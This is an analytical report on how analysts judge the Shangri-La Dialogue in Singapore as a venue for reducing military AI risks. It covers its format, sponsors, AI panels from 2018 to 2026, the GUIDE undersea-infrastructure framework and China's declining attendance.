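# The Shangri-La Dialogue as a venue for diplomacy on military AI risk: how analysts judge it

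## What the Shangri-La Dialogue is and how military AI came onto its agenda

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a yearly meeting of defence ministers, military officers and security analysts at the Shangri-La Hotel in Singapore. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based research institute, runs it with support from Singapore's government. The first Dialogue took place in 2002, and the event now falls on a weekend in late May or early June. IISS has included military AI in the programme since 2018. The term covers any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from sorting intelligence and choosing targets to autonomous weapons and nuclear command.

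Analysts disagree about whether such a meeting helps states reduce the risks of military AI or mainly displays the rivalry between the United States and China. Few have assessed how the Dialogue deals with AI in particular. Most assess it as defence diplomacy, meaning the contacts through which defence ministries and armed forces try to build trust and prevent conflict.

### How the weekend works

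The Reuters reporters Kok and Torode (2026), in *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit*, describe the Dialogue as a "free-wheeling informal gathering" whose guests include ministers, generals, intelligence chiefs and weapons makers. Its format is still fairly fixed. A head of state or government usually gives a keynote address on Friday evening. Over the next two days, ministers give plenary speeches, alone or in groups of two or three, and then take questions from the floor. The chair often collects several questions before anyone answers. In the transcript of IISS's *Second Plenary Session* (2023), the chair has nine or ten names on the list and asks five or six to speak in a row.

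Ministers can be selective in their answers. In 2024 an IISS trustee asked China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, how the audience could trust China, citing its cyber activity, its growing nuclear forces and its claims in the South China Sea. According to the summary in that year's proceedings (IISS, 2024), Dong addressed only the South China Sea.

Special sessions are smaller public roundtables, each on one subject, that run alongside the plenary speeches. IISS scheduled six in 2024, three at a time, so a delegate who went to the one on AI missed those on coast guards and humanitarian operations. The 2026 programme had only three.

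Much of the business happens in sideline meetings, which delegations hold privately in the hotel during the Dialogue, outside its public sessions. IISS arranged 91 two-party meetings in 2024 and put the total number of government meetings that weekend in the hundreds. Singapore's defence minister also hosts larger closed gatherings, including a 2026 roundtable with 31 visiting ministers and their representatives (de Souza, 2026, *Create new norms & sustain practical cooperation to face emerging challenges*). Outsiders learn only what the participants choose to release about such meetings.

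The agenda takes shape months before the Dialogue, at a "Sherpa" meeting that IISS convenes each January. The name is diplomats' nickname for officials who prepare for a summit. About 85 delegates from 33 countries, regional groupings and international organisations attended in January 2026, according to MINDEF's *Chan Chun Sing* (2026), a notice from Singapore's defence ministry. The delegates talk off the record, as InDiplomacy (2026) reported, and Singapore's defence minister told them that their discussions would "help shape" the Dialogue. A government that wants more time for AI can therefore ask for it there, though outsiders cannot check who asked for what.

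Delegations at the Dialogue do not negotiate a joint text, and the weekend ends without a binding communiqué. A minister can therefore speak without first clearing the wording with some fifty other delegations, and can leave without having promised anything. After the 2024 meeting, IISS published its own staff's summary of the speeches. Governments do sign agreements with each other during the weekend, but these cover only the signatories. In 2026, Singapore renewed a memorandum with Thailand on a military exercise and concluded another with Italy on defence supply chains.

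IISS counted 581 delegates in 2024, ten more than the year before. They included 32 ministers and 25 chiefs of defence, from 50 national delegations. About 300 journalists also attended. *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), from Singapore's MINDEF, gives official figures for 2026 of 44 countries, 54 "Ministerial-level" delegates, and more than 42 chiefs of defence and other senior defence officials. The increase from 32 to 54 is not good evidence of growth, because "ministerial-level" is probably a looser category than "minister", and the number of countries fell. The totals also don't show absences, such as that of China's defence minister, who attended in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026.

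### Who pays for it

According to its own description on the website of ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, IISS gets its income from sales of databases and publications, host-nation support for conferences, corporate sponsorship, research, consultancy and donations. The Dialogue draws on at least two of these sources, since Singapore supports it and companies sponsor it.

The top tier of sponsors in 2024 included only large aerospace and arms companies, namely Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. One tier down were Google, Oracle, Amazon's cloud division and Palantir, an American company whose software helps armed forces sort intelligence and pick targets. Anduril, an American maker of drones and other autonomous weapons, was in the tier below that. Palantir sponsored the Dialogue again in 2025, and the German military AI company Helsing was a sponsor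 in 2026, according to the Singapore news site Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026).

IISS states in the proceedings that it "owes no allegiance to any government" or to any other organisation, and that it alone decides what activities to conduct. It thanks its sponsors by name and tier but does not say how much they gave. Companies that sell military AI are among the sponsors, so they help pay for a forum that discusses its dangers. That is a reason to publish the amounts, but it is not evidence that a sponsor has changed a panel or a speech.

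### AI on the programme, 2018 to 2024

IISS held the Dialogue's first special session on AI and cyber warfare in June 2018, titled "New Strategic Technologies and the Future of Conflict". The only media delegate in the room was from the trade publisher Shephard. Its article *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats* reports the experts' main warning that governments had to act before these threats grew beyond anyone's ability to respond during a crisis.

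Jeanette Kwek, then deputy head of a foresight unit in Singapore's government, was a delegate that year. In *Reflections from the 17th Shangri-La Dialogue*, Kwek (2018) wrote that the session drew a good crowd, but that none of the main plenaries discussed new technology in any depth. Kwek thought this understandable in a forum that had always dealt with traditional geopolitics, but argued that robotics and AI deserved time in the plenaries. Counter-terrorism had also started out as a non-traditional subject and had since been given time there.

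For some years, military AI was discussed in the Dialogue's smaller meetings. The January 2022 Sherpa meeting covered emerging technologies, and the 2023 Dialogue opened with a special session on the security implications of "cyber and technological competition". The Diplomat's *At SLD 2023, ASEAN Defense Officials Must Tackle Tech Issues* (2023) previewed that session with a focus on ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The article treated the Dialogue as a source of ideas that officials could take to ASEAN's own defence ministers' meetings, where measures to prevent military miscalculation would be taken up.

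On 1 June 2024, the Dialogue held a session with AI in its title, "AI, Cyber Defence and Future Warfare". The four speakers were General Timothy Haugh, head of US Cyber Command; Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan's joint staff; Admiral Rob Bauer, chair of NATO's Military Committee; and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

According to the IISS summary, Haugh promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States had launched this non-binding set of principles, and 55 countries had endorsed it by then. He contrasted the American approach with that of countries that use AI to control their societies. Gulrez worried about small states, armed groups and technology companies getting the same tools, and asked for an international framework of rules.

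In remarks that NATO published, Bauer said each advance in technology has let armed forces destroy more, faster and more precisely, while "our ability to regulate is rapidly decreasing". He asked whether blocs with different rules could coexist if the world split into them. After two world wars, states had concluded that weapons needed controls, and Bauer hoped nobody would have to learn that lesson again. He did not oppose the technology itself. He pointed to Ukraine's successes and wanted partners to work together on tools that make the battlefield easier to see. NATO's account of the speech contains no proposal for a new agreement.

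In *ICRC president*, the published text of her speech, Spoljaric (2024) called on states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. These weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The treaty would ban those that are unpredictable or target people, and strictly limit the rest. Spoljaric was less demanding about AI that only advises a human commander, saying that human judgement "must remain central", above all where lives are at stake. The treaty would therefore not cover much of what armed forces already do with AI, where a program makes a suggestion and a person approves it.

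Staff of Business Executives for National Security (BENS), an American non-profit, took notes on the discussion, and BENS's *Highlights from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* records "support" for the 2026 deadline without naming any supporters. The IISS summary includes several appeals to governments but no commitment by any government.

China had no speaker on the panel. The Chinese minister, Dong Jun, touched on new technology in his plenary speech the next morning, calling for stronger security governance in emerging fields and telling countries to reject "technology blockades". His remarks on advanced technology concerned who gets to have it, while the American general had talked about how armed forces should use AI. They spoke in separate sessions, so neither had to respond to the other.

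After that, military AI moved into the main sessions, much as Kwek had wanted. In 2025 the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, raised it in a plenary on proliferation. By 2026 it came up in almost every session, according to Mothership, with the notable exception of the speech by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

### Why armed forces worry about AI

Most of the warnings at these sessions are about how fast decisions get made. AI can shorten each step of a military decision, from noticing something and working out what it means to choosing a response and acting. The side that finishes first has an advantage, so its opponent has a strong reason to automate as well, and the people making the decisions have less and less time to think. Spoljaric told the 2024 session that AI was already speeding up decisions about whom to target "in ways that surpass human cognitive capacity", and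 warned of unintended escalation. A Pakistani general made much the same case on a 2026 panel about strategic stability.

Over-trust in machine advice is a separate problem, though haste makes it worse. An officer whose program has flagged a hundred targets correctly will tend to approve the next one with less scrutiny, and with thirty seconds to decide may have no way to scrutinise it at all. A human is still nominally in charge, but the program may be wrong, or an enemy may have fed it false data. The Star's *Cyber, space, sea threats require new rules, more cooperation* (2025) reported that Brekelmans raised both possibilities that year, citing algorithms that misread intent and command systems that an adversary hacks or deceives.

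Both problems are most dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first or to escalate quickly in a crisis. AI could upset it even if humans keep control of the launch decision. A warning system that uses AI to interpret radar and satellite data could report an attack that is not happening. Leaders would have minutes to decide whether to believe it, and a system with a good record would be hard to doubt. A state might also fear that AI was helping a rival find its hidden missiles and submarines, which would give it a reason to use them early.

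Governments have familiar tools against dangers of this kind, such as hotlines, shared rules and limits on use. These are all forms of risk reduction, meaning steps between states that make accidental war, misreading or unwanted escalation less likely.

### Four kinds of result

Whether the Dialogue contributes to risk reduction depends on what counts as a contribution. People who praise or dismiss the Dialogue often have different results in mind, which can range from a panel to a treaty. This report uses its own scale of four kinds of result, in rising order. The scale does not come from IISS or any analyst.

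1. Public discussion: officials set out their views where others can hear and question them. The 2024 session on AI is an example.
2. Contact between officials: representatives of two sides talk directly. On the margins of the 2024 Dialogue Bauer met Lieutenant General Jing Jianfeng, a senior officer of China's joint staff. By NATO's account they discussed Ukraine and freedom of navigation; it does not mention AI.
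3. A standing channel: the two sides have an arrangement to keep talking, which outlasts any one meeting. NATO and China have held regular military talks since 2010, apart from a break during the COVID-19 pandemic.
4. A commitment: governments state publicly what they will or will not do, whether or not the promise binds them in law. The declaration that Haugh promoted is one about military AI.

The results are ordered by how much each requires of a government and how awkward it is to back out. The order is rough, because a hotline that nobody answers is worth less than one good conversation, and a vague commitment can be worth less than either.

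A result's origin matters as much as its rank. NATO's talks with China began long before Bauer flew to Singapore, and the American declaration originated elsewhere, with Haugh only promoting it at the Dialogue. Seventeen countries did launch GUIDE at the 2026 Dialogue, but it is a non-binding framework on protecting seabed cables and pipelines, not on AI.

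## The case that the Dialogue helps

The case for the Dialogue is that it puts the risks of military AI before people who command forces, makes private contact between governments easy, and gives smaller states a place to start practical work. The people who make this case mostly discuss defence diplomacy in general and say little about AI. Many also have ties to the host country, including Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, and several writers at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), which is part of a Singapore university.

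### Warning people who command forces

On 30 May 2026 the Dialogue held a special session called "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability". The discussion kept returning to AI, although a panel with that title would normally focus on nuclear forces and missile defence. The speakers included two commanders, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who leads a Pakistani army corps and the army's rocket force, and General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence. Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at China's National Defense University who led the Chinese delegation, also attended, as did Spoljaric of the Red Cross, who had spoken at the 2024 session on AI.

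Meng said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of their ongoing war on Iran, Mothership reported. He thought this might make armed forces more effective but could also take a war in a direction nobody controls. According to *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026), a report for the state-run China Daily, Meng said that humans must always keep control of weapons and that states should fill the "rules vacuum" around military uses of new technology. He said China would support a legally binding agreement once conditions were ripe, which leaves Beijing free to decide when that is.

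Zakria then said that the shrinking time for decisions creates a kind of fog in which "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", according to Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns*. He expected people in that position to act irrationally and take extreme actions. His audience had a recent example in the four-day war between Pakistan and India a year earlier.

Dawn's *Pakistan's 'resolute response' in May 2025 conflict debunked notion of space* (2026) gives the fullest account of Zakria's proposals. He asked for international norms on military AI, human oversight of decisions to use force, technical talks between states, and crisis channels that stay open even between rivals. He argued that norms would still let states compete and would make deterrence "more calculable", meaning that each side could better predict what the other would do.

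Eichelsheim called AI "a huge risk in escalation" but expected armed forces to use it anyway. He pointed out that Ukrainians already use it to anticipate Russian attacks. Spoljaric worried that attacks could be launched from thousands of kilometres away. "We don't know where the trigger is pulled," she said. To keep aid workers and civilians safe, Red Cross staff have to reach whoever is making the decisions, and they are often unsure where those people are.

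Phua (2026), in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, an RSIS commentary that does not discuss the Dialogue, argues that sensible precautions can also cause a crisis. This may be a more likely danger than the irrational commanders Zakria fears. Suppose an AI system flags unusual ship movements. The commander can't yet tell an exercise from an attack, so he raises readiness and sends some ships of his own. The other side sees those ships and takes precautions in turn. Soon each government is reacting partly to the effects of its own caution, though nobody has acted foolishly and the software has made no error.

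Before acting on such a warning, Phua suggests asking whether the other side will see the response, whether it can be reversed, and whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo or closes off options before anyone understands what is happening. A chief of defence could add these questions to his own procedures without waiting for a treaty, which is probably the best reason to raise the subject with such people. Others outside this panel have also warned about time. In September 2026 a group of US and Chinese security experts told their governments that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

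Delegates to the Dialogue neither vote nor adopt a text, so it could not have formally ranked AI above nuclear weapons, though some of the coverage could leave readers thinking it did. The headlines are the likely source of the confusion, and their claims go back to the emphasis of a single panel. Bloomberg's headline described AI dangers as dwarfing nuclear ones, although its report noted that nuclear weapons "still featured heavily". Meng, for instance, urged other states to copy China's pledge never to use them first. The Next Web's headline, *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, applied the panel's point to the whole summit, but the article is more careful and adds that the Dialogue produced no new agreement on military AI. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Experts Warn of AI's Escalating Risks in Military Decision-Making* (2026), then described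 AI as "possibly surpassing nuclear weapons" as a threat.

The main objection to the argument is that officers can warn about a risk while their own forces add to it. Officers can also easily warn about other countries' weapons. Meng's example was American and Israeli targeting. Zakria blamed Indian militarisation for instability and praised Pakistan's performance in the 2025 war.

Anubhav Shankar Goswami, a doctoral candidate at Murdoch University, criticized Zakria in ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026). Goswami expects Pakistan to put nuclear-capable cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines. India would then have to treat every such submarine as nuclear-armed, because it could not tell which ones were. Pakistan might read an ordinary hunt for submarines as an attack on its nuclear forces. Goswami judges a government's sincerity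 by whether its doctrines and deployments give an adversary more time to think. ThePrint is an Indian outlet and Goswami applies this test only to Pakistan, but it would be fair to apply it to every government on the panel. None of the reports of the session mentions a government changing a deployment or a procedure.

Spoljaric's own campaign supports the same conclusion. By August 2026 she had spoken about AI at the Dialogue twice. That month she and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, were still asking for the rules on autonomous weapons that she had wanted by that year, and they warned that the risks had "intensified" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

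### Making private contact cheap

The Dialogue lets a minister meet ten counterparts over a weekend in one hotel instead of flying to ten capitals. De Souza recounts Chan's schedule at the 2026 Dialogue. On Friday he had lunch with Hegseth, met the head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security bloc that includes China and Russia) and took Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, out for satay. On Saturday he had breakfast with ASEAN's defence ministers and tea with Malaysia's, hosted a roundtable, and showed Japan's minister around the city's gardens. His Sunday included another ministerial breakfast and a second roundtable.

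Mothership's reporters thought gatherings like the two lunches Chan hosted made the Dialogue useful. They wrote that he hosted more than 15 defence ministers at each and let them speak candidly, though the official count for the second is 10, including representatives. Chan said the first group talked about new technology, among other common challenges, while the second discussed misinformation, cyber risks and undersea infrastructure. The official account does not record whether military AI came up at either lunch.

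The meetings can also settle quarrels. Malaysia's minister publicly criticised Norway that weekend over missile sales, and Norway's minister then apologised to him on the sidelines for cancelling an export licence. Without the Dialogue, reaching that apology might have taken weeks of exchanging letters.

In an interview for Mothership's *We continue to welcome China's participation in future dialogues* (2025), Chan said that governments need not agree at such meetings, because talking makes them less likely to misread each other's intentions. His argument is about defence diplomacy in general. It applies to AI indirectly, because a minister who has to check a machine's warning quickly is better off already knowing the counterpart they call.

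*The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23* (Ho, 2026) makes a similar case, also without discussing AI. Ho, who coordinates the China programme at RSIS, was responding to Hegseth's statement at the Dialogue that the region needed "less Shangri-La" and more ships and submarines. Ho argued that defence and security are too important to leave to chance, that governments that stop talking are more likely to misperceive each other and miscalculate, and that even turning up to give a speech is better than silence.

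That modest claim supports talks in general more than the Dialogue itself. Ho expects defence diplomacy to continue "with or without the SLD" and accepts that smaller forums might suit sensitive subjects better. Military AI is surely one of those subjects, since generals would not want to discuss failures in their targeting software in front of 500 delegates.

The Dialogue makes contact easier only for governments that attend, and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, has not attended since 2024. Hou (2026), in *The 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, suggests that one cause was that last visit, when the chair repeatedly interrupted Dong's long answer about Taiwan and footage of the exchange spread on Chinese social media. Hou, an RSIS postgraduate who covered the 2026 meeting as a reporter, thinks this made China's defence establishment see the forum as unfriendly. If so, the public sessions have made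 it harder for China, one of the two governments that matter most for military AI, to take part in the private meetings.

The savings therefore go mainly to governments that already have good relations. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Advancing a Free and Open Indo-Pacific* (2026) describes its commander joining Hegseth for meetings with officials from "allied and partner nations", who have plenty of other chances to see him. Dong called for more dialogue on AI in September 2026, but he did so at Beijing's own Xiangshan Forum, as reported in CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Chan travelled to that forum. Meng used the special session in Singapore to call for a "healthy, stable and sustainable" relationship between the American and Chinese armed forces, according to China Daily (2026). As a professor, Meng can carry messages in both directions but is unlikely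 to have the authority to settle anything.

### Giving smaller states a place to start

GUIDE, the framework on undersea cables and pipelines, is the most concrete example the Dialogue's defenders can cite, though some of the work on it predates the Dialogue's involvement. *17 countries launch new framework for cooperation on critical underwater infrastructure* (2026), an article in the Singapore armed forces' magazine PIONEER, traces it to 2019 ASEAN guidelines on submarine cables. In February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers supported a paper by Singapore and Thailand on how their armed forces could help.

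At a Dialogue plenary that May, ministers from New Zealand, France and Finland called for new rules for cyberspace, outer space and the seabed, The Star reported. All three countries later joined GUIDE. Chan has said that delegates had serious conversations about undersea infrastructure that weekend, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, 16 other countries launch effort to protect critical underwater infrastructure* (2026).

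In 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers also adopted a concept paper by Brunei, Singapore and Thailand. MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* records that the paper already contained guiding principles for defence cooperation on the subject, so ASEAN deserves some of the credit for GUIDE. But cables run between regions, and Singapore wanted partners from outside South-East Asia, so it led the drafting of GUIDE as a wider text. 17 countries launched it on the sidelines of the Dialogue on 30 May 2026.

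MINDEF's *17 Countries Launch GUIDE Framework for Cross-Regional Defence Cooperation* (2026) lists nine European founders, five South-East Asian founders, and Australia, New Zealand and Qatar. The United States and China are not among them. w.media's *Hormuz blockade inspires launch of 17-nation underwater defence pact* (2026) also notes that Japan, South Korea and Indonesia are absent.

The text, MINDEF's *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)* (2026), asks little of anyone. Defence ministries that endorse it "aspire" to five principles:

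- They treat cables and pipelines as critical infrastructure.
- They respect the law of the sea and the jurisdiction of coastal states.
- They coordinate with other governments, private operators and international organisations.
- They leave the lead to civilian authorities and play a supporting role.
- They cooperate in practical ways, if they choose to.

The ministries are also interested in sharing information for early warning, holding technical workshops and exchanging emergency contacts. Any activity under GUIDE should be open to all of them, and none has to take part or pay. Other countries may join, and Chan said some were waiting for approval at home. When a delegate asked what should come next, he listed a common understanding of the law, shared information on how to protect cables, and real capabilities, according to Mothership's *Not pro or anti US or China, but pro Asean* (2026).

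Of the four kinds of result, GUIDE counts as a commitment, though a weak one. The points of contact may matter more than the principles, because they could grow into a standing channel. Chan seems to agree. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (2026), he said that part of GUIDE's value lay in the network it built, and that he hoped members would develop common practices before a crisis tested them.

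In *Shangri-La Dialogue Shows How International Cooperation is Going Back to Basics* (2026), RSIS researchers Teo and Jane Chan call GUIDE an example of "flexible multilateralism", a phrase from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Under this approach, countries with a common problem start work in a small group, without waiting for everyone to agree, and let others join later. Teo and Chan cite the Malacca Straits Patrol, in which Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand jointly guard a busy shipping lane. They accept that small groups may take decisions affecting states that had no say, and want such groups to complement the larger institutions. They don't apply the argument to AI.

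Hou goes further and calls the smaller powers the real winners of the 2026 Dialogue. Once a framework is established without a major power, that power can join only by accepting rules that others wrote. China faces this problem with the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Japan helped to rescue after the United States withdrew from its predecessor. Hou thinks GUIDE could put Beijing or Washington in the same position, and that its founders are "quietly writing the rules of the room". He also recognizes that rivalry between the great powers might dilute GUIDE or push it aside.

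A sceptic would reply that GUIDE contains hardly any rules. Dobell (2026), in *At sea amid ships, cables & drones*, found "plenty of tiptoe" in it. Russia and China are the obvious suspects in several recent cable cuttings, Dobell wrote, but the ministers avoided saying so. GUIDE leaves the hard questions, such as how to identify an attacker and who may act outside territorial waters, for its members to discuss. This vagueness probably helped get 17 signatures, and it leaves room for China to join. It also means that nobody will know how useful GUIDE is until somebody cuts a cable and the members have to respond.

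### Whether GUIDE could be a model for AI

Chan's speech treated AI and cables as new domains that need guardrails. He described a "Regulation Paradox", in which governments that regulate too early stifle innovation, while those that wait find bad habits too entrenched to change. He proposed letting coalitions of "the able and willing" go first, so that the most reluctant government can't hold up everyone else. He also claimed that governments have a common interest on AI, saying that "no government wants an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system".

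Governments very much want military AI they can control, which weakens the comparison with cables. Cables are a shared weakness, so a country that joins GUIDE gives up nothing it values and gains if its neighbours' cables are safer. But armed forces are competing for an advantage in military AI. A government that slows its targeting software to leave more time for human judgement puts itself at a disadvantage, and it can't easily see whether its rival has done the same. A cut cable can at least be detected as a lost connection, even if the culprit is hard to find.

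At the 2026 Dialogue, Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin of Malaysia's National Security Council made a more hopeful comparison with telecommunications, where technical standards eventually converged. He thought it obvious that AI standards should do the same, but doubted they would soon. "Humans", he said, "are stupid in that way." Different incentives may also be a reason, since telephone companies gain when their networks work together, while an army gains nothing obvious from making its software more like the enemy's.

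Membership is a bigger difficulty. Seventeen countries can watch a good deal of seabed and warn each other without American or Chinese help, but they can't do much about an American warning system that misreads a Chinese exercise. Hou's argument about writing the rules first doesn't solve this, because it depends on the absent power eventually wanting to join. China has a reason to want a trade agreement, which gives access to markets. AI principles adopted without the United States or China would offer the two countries little beyond a good reputation, and both could go on building whatever they liked.

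Some parts of GUIDE could still apply to military AI. Smaller states could exchange points of contact for incidents involving autonomous drones or ships, and their officers could compare how they check an AI system's recommendations before acting on them. Several already discuss such matters through REAIM, the separate summits on military AI that the Netherlands began. Chan cited work of this kind when he turned to AI, but he did not propose an AI version of GUIDE.

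The best candidate for a similar approach is probably the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, because a false alarm there endangers both sides and so looks more like a shared weakness. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that cooperation may have better prospects there than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. The centre has started a project to find workable measures that Beijing and Washington might accept, so the two governments missing from GUIDE would have to be involved from the start.

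## The case that the Dialogue displays rivalry and is the wrong forum

Critics complain that ministers at the Dialogue perform for an audience, that China no longer sends anyone with the authority to make agreements, and that the programme is too broad for a technical subject. They often treat these complaints as one, though each would need a different remedy. Holding talks in private would address the first and sending a Chinese minister would address the second, but neither would narrow the programme.

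Most of the critics judge defence diplomacy in general and never mention AI. The main exception is *Defence Diplomacy in a Time of Digital Threats* (Tan, 2026), but it treats AI as only one of several digital threats.

### Speeches made for an audience

The critics' best example is the 2023 Dialogue, where the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, shook hands but held no meeting. Cherry Hitkari, writing that year for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the lack of a meeting the conference's bleakest moment and the weekend a "lost opportunity". According to The Strategist's *US versus China in Asian security at Shangri-La dialogue* (2024), Austin had walked up to Li before dinner without warning, and the Chinese delegation dismissed this as an unfriendly act. In their speeches, Austin criticised Beijing's coercion and Li said that China's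 armed forces would "not hesitate for a second" to defend its sovereignty.

The obstacles Hitkari describes all came from outside the Dialogue. Li was under American sanctions. The US secretary of state had cancelled a visit to Beijing over a Chinese spy balloon, and the American and Canadian militaries had just accused a Chinese warship of unsafe behaviour near their own ships in the Taiwan Strait. Any other venue would have faced the same problems, and Austin met Li's successor at the Dialogue a year later. The 2023 episode is better evidence that a convenient venue can't produce a meeting once a government has decided against it than that the Dialogue is the wrong forum.

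The complaint that the Dialogue is a performance is older than that. *Not much dialogue at Shangri-La* (2019), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, The Strategist, called the event "a vast exercise in public diplomacy". The acting US defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, had given a formulaic speech. He also described giving China's minister, Wei Fenghe, a coffee-table book of photographs showing Chinese vessels transferring oil at sea. The present was a dig at China for helping North Korea avoid sanctions. In 2024 The Strategist compared the weekend to Kabuki, the stylised Japanese theatre, because the US defence secretary always opened Saturday's programme and the Chinese minister always opened Sunday's.

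Neither article mentions AI, and both describe some benefits of the Dialogue. The 2019 article described it as an invaluable chance to take the region's "strategic temperature". The 2024 article pointed to the value of questions from experts in the audience. Dewi Fortuna Anwar, an analyst from Jakarta, asked Austin how he would manage closer talks with Beijing while coercion in the South China Sea continued. She added that her region also worried that "if you guys get too cosy, we also get trampled". Neither Washington nor Beijing would have had much reason to raise that concern in a private meeting. Ministers sometimes address such questions directly, as Wei did in 2019 when asked about Tiananmen and Xinjiang.

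A speech can show whether a government is willing to talk about military AI, and questions can show how far that willingness goes. But neither will show how much time an officer gets to check a target that a machine has picked.

The American speech became much milder in 2026, which is hard to explain if the Dialogue only displays the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. *Making Shao-Lin out of Shangri-La* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, counts 27 references to China or its Communist Party in Hegseth's 2025 speech and seven in 2026. He mentioned Taiwan five times in 2025 and not at all in 2026. In 2025 he also raised Chinese cyber theft and harassment in the South China Sea.

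The count somewhat exaggerates the change. Hegseth still spoke of "rightful alarm" about China's military build-up and warned about an unnamed "hegemon" that can only be China (Hegseth, 2026, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*). But he also said relations were better than they had been in many years, which is not how he talked in 2025.

The Takshashila Institution attributes the milder tone to the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing two weeks earlier. If that is right, hostility isn't inherent to the Dialogue, but ministers there are mostly reporting a relationship that their leaders manage elsewhere. The institution itself draws the harsher conclusion that the leaders' summitry worked well enough to make the other voices in Singapore "matter much less".

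Other disputes also took up part of the Dialogue. China's delegation accused Japan of reviving militarism, and Japan criticised China's military expansion. The Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) described this exchange as sharper than any between China and the United States. In *At Shangri-La, Washington and Southeast Asia talked past each other*, Marston (2026), who directs the Lowy Institute's Southeast Asia programme, wrote that the starkest divide was between Washington and its own partners. Marston compared Hegseth's speech with the keynote by Vietnam's leader, To Lam. To Lam warned against "uncontrolled competition" and a world in which big fish eat small fish, while Hegseth wanted allies and partners to spend 3.5 per cent of national income on defence. Marston argued that this demand conflicts with a softer line on China, since higher budgets would support Beijing's claim that its neighbours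 are encircling it.

Marston does not discuss AI, though Mothership counted To Lam's keynote among the sessions preoccupied with it.

Politeness at the Dialogue can also make misunderstanding more likely, according to the Asia New Zealand Foundation's *You can sit by the fire in your Shangri-La summit* (2025). Many governments at the 2025 Dialogue were negotiating over trade with Washington and hedged what they said. The foundation thought this cooled tempers but meant that delegates heard party lines and half-truths. The paper mentions AI only in passing, as part of the command systems used in Ukraine. But its point applies well to risk reduction, because a government trying not to misread a rival's AI systems needs accurate information from that rival more than it needs courtesy.

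### Why China's minister stays away

China first sent a delegation to the Dialogue in 2007. Before 2019, a deputy chief of staff or a vice president of a military academy usually led the delegation, and the only defence minister to attend came in 2011. Defence ministers attended in 2019 and from 2022 to 2024. The Dialogue was not held in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic.

In 2025 Beijing sent Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng of its National Defense University and a group of colonels, without saying why. Breaking Defense's *At Shangri-La, one question dominated* (2025) reports asking more than a dozen delegates for an explanation and finding that "no one really had an answer". Hegseth made use of this in his speech, noting "that we are here this morning, and somebody else isn't". Singapore's minister, Chan, was gentler, saying that if China felt the world did not understand it, it should use every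 opportunity to be heard, including the Dialogue.

The 2026 delegation was even more junior, led by Meng, a professor. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel in the delegation, conceded to Reuters that its level was "relatively low this time" (Malay Mail, 2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, questioned whether so many researchers could speak for Beijing with any authority.

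Analysts give several reasons for the absences. Ho thinks Beijing's interest was lukewarm to begin with because it believes the Dialogue favours Western viewpoints. He thinks it relies on its own Xiangshan Forum instead. Bilahari Kausikan, a veteran Singaporean diplomat, gave Beijing's belief some support when he told Reuters that the Dialogue had always been mainly about anchoring the United States in South-East Asia. He said a Chinese minister would be "nice but not essential".

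Still, China held the same suspicion in years when its minister attended, so this can't be the whole explanation. Hou's account fits the dates better, since the hostile questioning of Dong in 2024 came just before the first absence. Hou also reports an explanation that circulated in 2025, that Beijing found Hegseth discourteous and wanted to observe him before agreeing to a formal meeting. In May 2026, Trump and Xi had just parted on good terms, and a speech in Singapore would have obliged Dong to restate China's disagreements with Washington in public. Hou adds that Dong had little prospect of blocking American arms sales to Taiwan by attending.

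Deng Yuwen (2026), in Foreign Policy's *China Is Too Big for Shangri-La*, agrees that Beijing wanted to avoid a public confrontation but also reads the absence as a sign of confidence. Deng says China's minister used to attend because China needed to speak at international forums. According to the Takshashila Institution, the former ambassador Cui Tiankai also saw an advantage in the junior delegation, arguing that articulate military scholars could defend China's position without giving Washington a senior official to grill. Chong, however, thinks Beijing was avoiding tough questions. Malay Mail gives Taiwan and the effect of corruption purges on China's forces as examples.

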